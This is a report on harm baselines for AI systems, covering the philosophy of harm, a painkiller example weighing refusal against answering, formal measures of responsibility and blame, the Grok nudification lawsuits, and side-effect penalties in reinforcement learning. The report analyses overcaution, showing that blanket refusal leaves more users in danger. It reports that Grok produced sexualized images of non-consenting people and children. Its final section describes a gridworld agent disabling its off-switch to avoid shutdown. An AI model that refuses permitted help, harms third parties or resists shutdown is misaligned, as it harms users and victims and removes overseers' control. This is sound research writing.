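In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) defends his view that no alternative is the correct comparison in every conversation. To say that an act harmed someone is to say that it left them worse off than the "appropriate" alternative would have, and the conversation helps to determine which alternative that is. In an example quoted by Eggleston, Norcross's father leaves him half the estate in his will. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. It may be true to say that the will harmed him when the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him when the conversation is about how he treated his father.

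Eggleston objects that people don't use "harm" as they use "here" or "I". If Norcross were right, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called that act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act wasn't harmful." Norcross answers that other words have turned out to work this way. People once thought the standards of politeness were universal, and now mostly accept that "polite" refers to different standards in different settings.

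For plain statements of harm, Eggleston compares the act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. The test case is a machine with a hundred buttons. If nobody presses one, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 makes the agony slightly milder, button 98 makes it a little milder still, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it altogether. If someone presses button 99, Norcross thinks this obviously harms the victim, who needn't have suffered at all. Eggleston replies that pressing it benefits the victim slightly, though only a monster would have chosen that button.

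To support this, Eggleston reverses the case. A machine is about to give Vincent extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that reduces it very slightly, when she could have pressed one that removed it altogether. Reasoning parallel to Norcross's implies that she benefited Vincent, because she could have left him with no pleasure from the machine. Yet it seems plain that she took something from him. This is a good argument for using what was going to happen anyway as the baseline.

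Norcross has two replies. One is that once we know what every button does, and that button 0 was just as easy to press, we learn nothing more about what the person should have done by calling button 99 a benefit, as Eggleston does.

The other reply is more damaging because it shows that comparing an act with inactivity and comparing it with absence can give opposite results. Suppose a bystander would have pressed button 0 but leaves after seeing someone at the controls. Pressing 99 is a benefit compared with that person sitting still, since the victim would then have suffered the full agony. But it is a harm compared with that person never having been there, because the bystander would have prevented all the suffering. Eggleston defends both comparisons without choosing between them, and at most one can be the meaning of "harm".

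In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong sees a difficulty for Norcross too, since it is hard to specify which alternative is appropriate in a given context. He suggests making the comparisons without claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one.

Bradley calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. He considers the counterfactual account the best available, but thinks the omission problem and preemption are very serious faults in it. He doesn't think an account like Norcross's rescues the notion, because harm would then have no moral importance of its own. Much of this is persuasive when someone has a complete list of the options and their results, as with the buttons. Testers of AI systems rarely have such a list. They usually report a single figure for harm, which depends on a comparison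 whether or not they name it.

### A question about two drugs

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether he can take a new painkiller with his heart medicine, and the combination is dangerous. The assistant might warn him, refuse to discuss medicines, say only that most people tolerate the painkiller well, or tell him the combination is safe.

Suppose he has a 5% chance of taking the dangerous combination after a correct warning, 30% after a refusal, 50% after the vague answer, which he interprets as a yes, and 90% after the wrong answer. The chance would be 30% if the assistant returned nothing and 5% if he had asked a competent pharmacist. The table shows how each reply changes this chance, in percentage points. The last column uses the input baseline.

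| Reply | Against silence | Against a pharmacist's answer | Against the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Benefit (25 lower) | No harm | No harm added |
| Refusal | No harm | Harm (25 higher) | No harm added |
| Vague answer | Harm (20 higher) | Harm (45 higher) | No harm added |
| Wrong answer | Harm (60 higher) | Harm (85 higher) | Harm added, if the classifier can tell that the answer is wrong |

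Comparing the replies with the request is the least useful option here, because the man's question and the wording of all four replies are harmless. A classifier trained on abusive or violent language would pass all four, including the one most likely to put him in hospital.

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, gives a general argument for using something like silence as the comparison. He rejects comparisons with the person's earlier state, because a treatment that only slowed a patient's decline would then count as a harm. He also rejects comparisons with what the agent was morally required to do. If you have to throw a rock at a dog to stop it from attacking your toddler, you do exactly what you should, but you still harm the dog. If you promise your in-laws a favor and do slightly less than you promised, you still help them.

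Using the pharmacist's answer as the baseline can count a helpful warning as a harm. If a slightly clumsy warning leaves the man with an 8% chance of taking both drugs, he is far safer than he would have been with silence. But the pharmacist's answer would have left him with a 5% chance, so against that baseline the warning adds 3 percentage points of harm.

Immerman thinks doing nothing can be wrong. Someone who ignores the niece they are supposed to be watching at the beach, and lets her drown, has done something terrible, even if we call it a failure to help rather than harm. Similarly, we could say that the refusal did the man no harm but that the assistant should have warned him. This view is coherent, but it is of little use to a tester whose report records harm and not failures to help.

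Silence as a comparison also has the ambiguity that Norcross found in Eggleston's view, because it could mean an assistant that says nothing or no assistant at all. Suppose the man would have called the pharmacy if he had no assistant on his phone, but he asked the assistant first, and the pharmacy had closed by the time the assistant refused. The refusal made no difference compared with an assistant that stayed silent, but it raised his chance of taking both drugs from 5% to 30% compared with having no assistant.

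Refusal is a worse baseline than any of these, because a refusal would then score zero whatever happened to the man, just as the doctor who followed the guidelines did. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question. The assistant either refuses them all or answers them all, with 980 correct warnings and 20 wrong answers. Suppose also that anyone who would take both drugs after a better reply would also take them after a worse one.

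| | Refuse everyone | Answer everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People who take both drugs | 300 | 67 |
| People harmed, compared with a refusal | 0 | 12 |
| People harmed, compared with a pharmacist's answer | 250 | 17 |

The 12 people got a wrong answer and would have stayed safe after a refusal. A tester who counted only harms measured against refusal would prefer the assistant that refuses everyone, even though it leaves 233 more people taking a dangerous combination. Counting benefits as well helps, but a designer who is averse enough to harm would still prefer refusal. With the harm-penalized utility from *Counterfactual harm*, and one unit of utility for each person who avoids the combination, refusing everyone scores higher once λ reaches 20.

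A better default would depend on what the user can reasonably expect, as it did for the two waiters. If a company offers its assistant as a source of health advice, users can reasonably expect roughly what a pharmacist would tell them, and a refusal that leaves them in danger should count against the assistant. An assistant built into a racing game that won't discuss heart medicine is more like the European customer who leaves no tip, because its users have little reason to expect medical advice from it.

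Refusal still works as a comparison for the degrading picture, because turning the user away does no harm to the colleague, whose harm we are measuring. The case of the man with the heart medicine is different because the person the assistant turns away is also the person who gets hurt.

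## Whether the user's request moves responsibility to the user

When the user asks for the degrading picture and passes it round the office, the colleague loses 50 points of well-being. On the causal account, the system's output is one of the causes. The company that runs the image generator can accept this and still say that the responsibility lies with the user.

### The user as author

The argument for blaming the user starts from ordinary tools. If someone buys a kitchen knife and stabs a neighbor with it, we blame the buyer and not the shop, because the buyer knew what knives do and freely chose to stab someone. Lawyers call this an intervening act. When one person's free and informed decision comes between another person's contribution and the harm, they attribute the harm to the person who made the decision. On this view, the user is the author of the degrading picture, and the image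 generator is a tool, much like a typewriter.

A request moves responsibility to the user only if it was free and informed. The user who asked for a beach photo didn't ask for anything degrading, so that user isn't responsible if the result is degrading. The argument therefore leads to the same conclusions as the input baseline.

But in the knife case, the buyer stabs the neighbor after the shop sells the knife, whereas the user makes the request before the system does anything. A better comparison is a painter who accepts a commission for a degrading portrait of the client's colleague. The painter does the work after the client's choice, knowing what the client wants, so that choice doesn't come between the work and the portrait. Most people would blame both. The user's decision to share the picture does come after the system's output, so the intervening-act argument is stronger for what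 happens at the office than for the picture's existence.

The company decides in advance which requests its image generator will accept, so it is like a studio owner who tells the painters to take every commission. A defender of the company could reply that a painter has a conscience and an image generator doesn't. That is a reason not to blame the generator, but it doesn't excuse the company.

People who make the typewriter argument also tend to assume that responsibility is a fixed sum, so that any share the user bears reduces the company's. Guilt doesn't usually work like this. If a getaway driver waits outside while a partner robs a bank, the robber's guilt doesn't reduce the driver's. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum. If a court values the colleague's loss at $50,000, every dollar the user pays is one the company doesn't have to. A contract can change who pays, but it doesn't change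 what either party did.

### Whose consent

A request matters in another way when the person making it is the one who might get hurt. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes how a user had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, put a bikini on a well-known photo of the actor Ben Affleck smoking. Musk then asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with his own. Techdirt notes that some people will find this more acceptable because Musk did it to himself.

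On most accounts of harm, a person can be harmed by something they consented to. For example, a novelist who asks a chatbot for a savage review may be miserable for a week. But by asking, the novelist has given up most of the right to complain. Feinberg's definition of harm requires the violation of a right, so under it there may be no harm at all.

Consent also covers only what the person understood. The man who asked whether he could take a painkiller with his heart medicine consented to advice but not to false advice, so his question doesn't make him responsible for a wrong answer. If the assistant had warned him correctly and he had taken both drugs anyway, he would bear far more of the responsibility.

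The colleague in the picture did not consent, and the user can't consent for them. The user can even say in the request that the person has not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualized images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. It is hard to see how such a request could reduce anyone's responsibility toward the person in the picture.

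### Degrees of responsibility

If responsibility isn't a fixed sum, we need some other way to say how much each party has. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a formula for the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on this party's act. If the act didn't cause the outcome, the degree is 0. The formula relies on an older version of the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use. The older version lets us change other facts as well as keep them fixed.

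Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote decides the result, since 10–1 would also have been a win. Five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

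The table applies the formula to some cases from earlier in the report as well as to the election.

| Case | Party | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election won 11–0 | Each voter | 5 | 1/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | Each supporter of the winner | 0 | 1 |
| One user, one generator, no alternative | The user | 0 | 1 |
| | The generator | 0 | 1 |
| One user who shares pictures from two generators | The user | 0 | 1 |
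| | Each generator | 1 | 1/2 |
| Five asbestos mines, any two of them fatal | Each owner | 3 | 1/4 |

With one user and one generator, the picture required both the user's request and the system's compliance. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the user's full responsibility does not reduce the system's. The two degrees add up to 2, just as the degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

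When the user shares pictures from two generators, the outcome depends on either one only if we suppose that the other refused, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This seems better than the but-for test, which assigned no responsibility to either generator or to any of the mine owners.

Oddly, though, the formula lowers a company's degree of responsibility whenever another careless company also supplies the picture. If the user had collected the same picture from ten generators, each would have a degree of only 1/10, although each did exactly what it would have done alone.

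The formula also doesn't measure the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers voters who control different numbers of votes and can split them. Suppose one voter has 1,000 votes, another has one, and both support the winner. The first voter's degree of responsibility is 1, but the second's is still 1/2, because if the first voter split their votes 500–500, the single vote would decide the election.

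Responsibility is harder to measure when a backup never acts. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if we can imagine that she didn't throw and Billy's rock still didn't hit. But Billy has perfect aim, so we might rule that out as unreasonable. We would then have to suppose that Billy didn't throw either, which lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. Likewise, if a company's user would otherwise have gone to a rival, the company's degree of responsibility can be 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined scenarios the modeler allows.

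Chockler and Halpern don't intend any of these figures as moral verdicts. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They write that President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. After they all fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the live bullets were equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles,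 each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In both requests, the user has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the picture, since it wouldn't exist without a prompt. But if the user who asked for a beach photo thought there was at most a one in 1,000 chance of getting something degrading, that user's degree of blame is at most 0.001. The user who asked for the degrading picture, and was sure of getting it, has a degree of blame of 1.

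The user and the company may both know that one mild beach prompt in 1,000 produces a degrading picture, but the user sends one prompt, while the company releases a generator that will receive a great many. The company can therefore be almost certain that some degrading pictures will result, so its degree of blame for the existence of such pictures is close to 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives and what they would have cost. They first compare an action a with an alternative a′ by asking how much likelier a made the bad outcome:

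δ = max{0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)}

They then reduce the result if the alternative was expensive:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N

Here c is the cost of each action, and N is a number larger than the cost of any option. Cost matters because we don't usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob would have had to give up his own life to do it. The larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent. The final degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

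In the earlier example of the harmful request, there is a 90% chance that the user shares the picture and a 60% chance that a refused user gets one elsewhere. The chance that a degrading picture goes round the office is therefore 0.9 if the generator complies and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if it refuses, so δ is 0.36. If refusing costs the company 10 and N is 100, the company's blameworthiness is 0.36 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32. The user could have made no request, at no cost, so the user's blameworthiness is 0.9.

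The company therefore comes out less blameworthy than the user, mostly because it has competitors and not because the user made the request. If there were no other tools, the company's figure would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the user's would stay at 0.9. Counting the competitors lowers the company's figure by the same reasoning that makes marginal risk look small.

An explicit request can make the company more blameworthy, as well as the user, because it shows the company what is likely to happen. A shop has little reason to expect a stabbing when it sells a knife to someone who wants to chop onions, but it has every reason to when the customer has just announced a plan to stab a neighbor.

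An image generator handles requests without anyone at the company reading them, so the company may say it didn't know what people were asking for. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this by letting us judge someone by the beliefs they should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. If the drug's literature contained a specific warning and the doctor was too lazy to read it, the doctor's sincere belief that the drug was safe is no excuse. A company that doesn't test its generator is in much the same position.

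Their formula is less convincing when many parties act at once. They imagine a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each fisherman justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway, each has very little blameworthiness, and the total can be far below 1. But the group has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1 when treated as a single agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help divide the group's blameworthiness among its members, but leave the details to further research. A company might also choose an N that suits it. If N were 11 in the earlier example, a cost of 10 would cut the company's blameworthiness from 0.32 to about 0.03.

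Intention separates the user from the company more clearly. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, roughly, someone intends an outcome if they wouldn't have acted had the action not affected it. The user wouldn't have typed the request if it had no effect on whether a degrading picture existed. The company would presumably run its generator even if nobody got a degrading picture from it, so it doesn't intend those pictures. This difference matters morally, but people can be blameworthy for things they didn't intend, as the doctor was.

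### Model, developer or deployer

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can apply to the model itself, because it requires only that the model's output was a cause. Blame also requires beliefs, and blameworthiness requires both beliefs and a choice between options with different drawbacks. People disagree about whether any AI model has beliefs in the relevant sense, and reproaching an image generator has little point. For the systems discussed here, it makes more sense to blame the developer, which trains the model and decides what it should refuse, and the deployer, which makes it available to users.

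The developer and the deployer may be different companies. Suppose a developer supplies a generator that refuses degrading requests, and a deployer turns the refusals off before adding the generator to an office app. The deployer's decision is free and informed, and it comes after the developer's work. The intervening-act argument is therefore a much stronger defense for the developer than it was for the company that complied with the user's request.

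### How rules treat requests

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It calls an output instructed if a user, or a business that has built a product on Claude, explicitly asked for it, and uninstructed if it came from Claude's own judgment. Anthropic generally holds uninstructed behavior to a higher standard. It also regards direct harm as generally worse than facilitated harm, which happens through someone else's free actions.

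Under these distinctions, the degrading picture is uninstructed after the mild request and instructed after the harmful one. Its circulation is facilitated harm in both cases, because the user decides to share it. The harmful request therefore lowers the standard in one respect but doesn't remove it, whereas subtracting the prompt's score from the picture's score would remove it. Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people, and here the colleague is one of those people.

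The constitution also lists counterfactual impact as a factor to weigh, along with the probability and severity of harm and the benefits of helping. The rival tools are therefore relevant again, but only as one consideration. These rules guide the model's conduct and don't determine who has to compensate the colleague.

One question for courts in the United States is whether a company is responsible for content that a user helped to create. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for content that someone else provided, but not for content that the website helped to create or develop. The leading case on this distinction is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008).

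Roommates.com required people looking for shared housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. Fair housing groups sued the site for discrimination. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008), the court held that a website can lose its immunity if it "materially contributes" to the allegedly illegal content, as opposed to providing "neutral" tools. The site therefore had no immunity for the required questions or for the matching based on the answers, but it kept its immunity for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

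A defendant can lose immunity and still win the case. Goldman (2008) explains in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)* that the judges voted 8–3 to deny immunity and sent the case back to the trial court, which still had to consider whether the site had broken the housing law.

The comparison between an image generator's prompt field and the blank box on Roommates.com seems weak, even when the user asked for exactly the picture the generator drew. A company could make the comparison because users can type anything, and the same tool will draw a birthday cake or a degrading picture. But Roommates.com published what people wrote in the box as written, while an image generator turns one sentence into a detailed picture. If the picture is illegal, the generator supplied most of what makes it so. The comparison is weaker still after the mild request, when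 nothing illegal came from the user. A chatbot that only repeated a user's insult would be much closer to the box.

The material contribution test resembles the input baseline, since both depend on what the system added to what the user provided. They differ in what counts as an addition, because a court can treat drawing a picture as a contribution in itself, even if the user described everything in it.

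### The dispute over Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could upload a photo of a real person and have Grok generate an image of that person undressed. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this took only a few words and a picture, and that some victims were children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* adds that the photos were often ordinary ones from the internet, and that celebrities and politicians were among the targets.

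Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes a court order that cites a study of the first 11 days after a social media site launched a one-click image editor. The quoted passage doesn't name the site. In the study, about 65% of the pictures people made were photorealistic sexualized images, some 3 million in all, or 190 a minute. Roughly 23,000 of them showed children, the same number Vergnolle gives for Grok. To the extent that users had asked for these images, a test that counted only harm beyond the request would have detected little harm.

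Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt. *Human vs machine*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, describes Musk's position as "always hate the player, and never the game".

xAI took this position to court in July 2026. It sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. This was the company's first lawsuit against a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports, and xAI was meanwhile facing lawsuits that argued the opposite. xAI relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which it wants the man to cover what it has to pay because of lawsuits by his victims. The complaint says that Grok is "not a safe harbor for illegal, harmful, or abusive conduct" and that the terms forbid undressing real people. It adds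 that in 2026 xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

The man may well be guilty of everything xAI alleges. But an indemnity clause only transfers xAI's costs to him. Even if he repaid every dollar, that wouldn't show that xAI was right to offer a tool that would do this. The clause also doesn't bind the victims, who never agreed to it.

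Users may not have agreed to Grok's terms at all. In August, a federal judge in California ruled in a separate privacy case that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. That ruling concerned a clause on where users can sue, and the Texas court hearing the indemnity case might disagree. Still, it is hard to argue that people accepted responsibility through terms they had little chance to notice.

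Techdirt objects that Musk had treated the trend as fun and drawn attention to it. His bikini picture did advertise what Grok would do, but it was of himself, so it didn't endorse doing the same to people who hadn't agreed.

One of the lawsuits against xAI alleges that a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of his 11-year-old stepdaughter. According to Techdirt, the suit says he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. If that is true, his choice of tool depended on xAI's choice of safeguards, and xAI can't easily claim that he would have done as much damage with a competitor's product. Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has produced, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. A company that did this would use its users' requests to shape what the model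 does for later users.

No court has yet accepted these allegations. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in late September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, calls the case a test of an AI company's liability for what its system produces.

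Minnesota has gone further and made the provider liable by statute. Its law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation for platforms that let users "nudify" images of people. xAI sued to block the law on First Amendment grounds, with support from the US Justice Department. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that on September 4 a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues.

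Judge Donovan Frank's order, which Klasfeld quotes, is relevant to xAI's view that the user should answer for the pictures. Frank accepted that the state could act on its conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough", and he noted that many of the images may stay online forever. That is a good reason to regulate the provider however guilty the user is, since suspending an account doesn't remove the copies other people have saved. Frank has not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment, and free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, think some of its wording goes too far.

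Regulators in Britain and the European Union are also investigating X, which deploys Grok. Britain's Ofcom opened its investigation in January. The News International reports that by mid-October Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, and had disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, so they should plan for users' requests. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X will have trouble arguing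 that it could not have expected its users' requests.

An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new laws are the best approach and would rather the Commission enforce existing ones.

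## Baselines in impact measures and side-effect penalties

A request rarely covers everything that happens when an AI agent carries it out. If a user tells a robot to carry a box across a room and there is a vase in the way, the robot may break the vase because going around it takes longer. A user who requests a degrading picture is responsible for it, but nobody asked the robot to break the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent makes to the world that its task did not call for.

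Designers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to maximize a reward that the designers define. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't reduce it. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they would also have to think of the carpet, the cat and everything else in the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives some reason to hope for a general remedy. Side effects may be more alike from task to task than the tasks are, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Also, because the world already suits people fairly well, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

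An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for breaking either a vase or some eggs. If walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, the robot goes round it. If an omelette is worth 50 points, the robot breaks the eggs. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe this kind of restraint as the "do nothing else" part of a task.

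### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would restrain even a very powerful AI with a dangerous goal. Their formula is

U = u − μR

where u is the goal, such as making paperclips, R is the AI's impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no number of paperclips could pay for transforming the world.

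Their baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the starting signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future if the signal gets through (X) with the future if it doesn't (¬X).

Every action changes something, if only the positions of some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a vast number of coarser facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all these facts, then

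R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

If turning on the AI raises the probability of one combination from 0.20 to 0.21 and changes no other combination's probability by more than that, R is 0.01. Because R is based on probabilities, it also doesn't count accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The result is important, but many other trivial things could have produced it, so they don't want to call the breakfast high impact.

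### Measuring the change

Later researchers wrote penalties they could test in gridworlds, which are simple games played on a grid of squares. The crudest measure is unreachability, or how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when return is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, fixes this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

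d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max{0, reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x)}

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the undiscounted version, if the world is predictable, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The discounted version also accounts for distance. With a discount of 0.99, a state three steps away counts as 0.99³, or about 0.97.

Suppose a room contains two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in either case.

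Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. It penalizes an action a for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

reward(a) = r(a) − λ × penalty(a) / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

Qᵢ(a) is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could get 10 points from each after doing nothing, but 6 from the first and 12 from the second after some action. The changes add up to a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, which is 30% of the 20 points available after doing nothing. If λ is 0.67, the penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

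The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent a side effect. They explain that goals overlap. Breaking expensive factory equipment makes it harder to produce many different products, so it will probably interfere with the right goal even if nobody has specified that goal correctly.

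### Three baselines

The starting state is the obvious baseline, and it works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues use a game set in a sushi restaurant to show what can go wrong when other things change it too. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

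This simplified example has only two states, eaten and uneaten, and both are reachable at the start. After the customer eats, the uneaten state is no longer reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. If the agent takes the dish away, both states remain reachable and the penalty is 0. With 50 points for reaching the goal and β at 10, the agent gets 45 points if it lets the customer eat and 50 if it takes the food, a behavior called interference.

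The second baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it.

But this baseline can lead an agent to undo a rescue, which researchers call offsetting. In another of the games, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so saving it counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step on which its vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. If it leaves the vase off the belt for the remaining 15 steps, it ends with 35 points. If it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later, it ends with 47.

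Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and leaving the vase where it is afterward adds no penalty.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects, however. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building and the vase takes three steps to hit the ground. By the third step, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. The usual solution is to simulate two futures when the agent lets go. In one, the agent drops the vase and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized immediately.

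Simulating both futures still isn't always enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for breaking the vase and 1 point for the extra step of closing the door. With stepwise inaction, the agent gets the 5-point penalty when it opens the door, because doing nothing after that would leave the door open. Closing the door doesn't remove this penalty, so it only raises the total to 6. If the measure penalizes any change, the total is 11, because closing the door changes what was about to happen to the vase. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the penalty is 5 for leaving the door open and 1 for closing it, so the agent closes it.

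### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure with a simple learning agent. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a game in which the agent has to move a box out of its way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push the box somewhere it can be moved back from.

| Game | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
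|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Unreachability passes; the other two measures fail | All pass | All pass |
| Leave the rescued vase alone | All pass | Undiscounted measures pass if they ignore gains; most others fail | All pass |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Unreachability fails; the other two pass | Unreachability fails; the other two pass | Unreachability fails; the other two pass |

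Unreachability passes the sushi test only because its penalty has no influence there. The exact starting layout is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1. The vase result depends on discounting because breaking a whole vase takes a few steps. With discounting, those steps count as a small loss, which the agent can avoid by putting the vase back. Without discounting, the broken state counts as fully reachable, so there is nothing to offset.

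These tests favored the penalties in one respect. For each penalty, the researchers chose the β that gave the best score for what the designers really wanted, and designers who hadn't foreseen a side effect couldn't tune β that way.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when it used stepwise inaction, penalized any change and simulated both futures. Changing any one of these choices made it fail at least one gridworld. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with the same baseline and a penalty for any change. The details of the penalty therefore seem to matter more than whether it counts states or goals.

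### Losses, changes and harm

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes gains too. Penalizing gains matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. In one of the five games, the agent will be shut down within two steps unless it disables the switch. A shut-down agent can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

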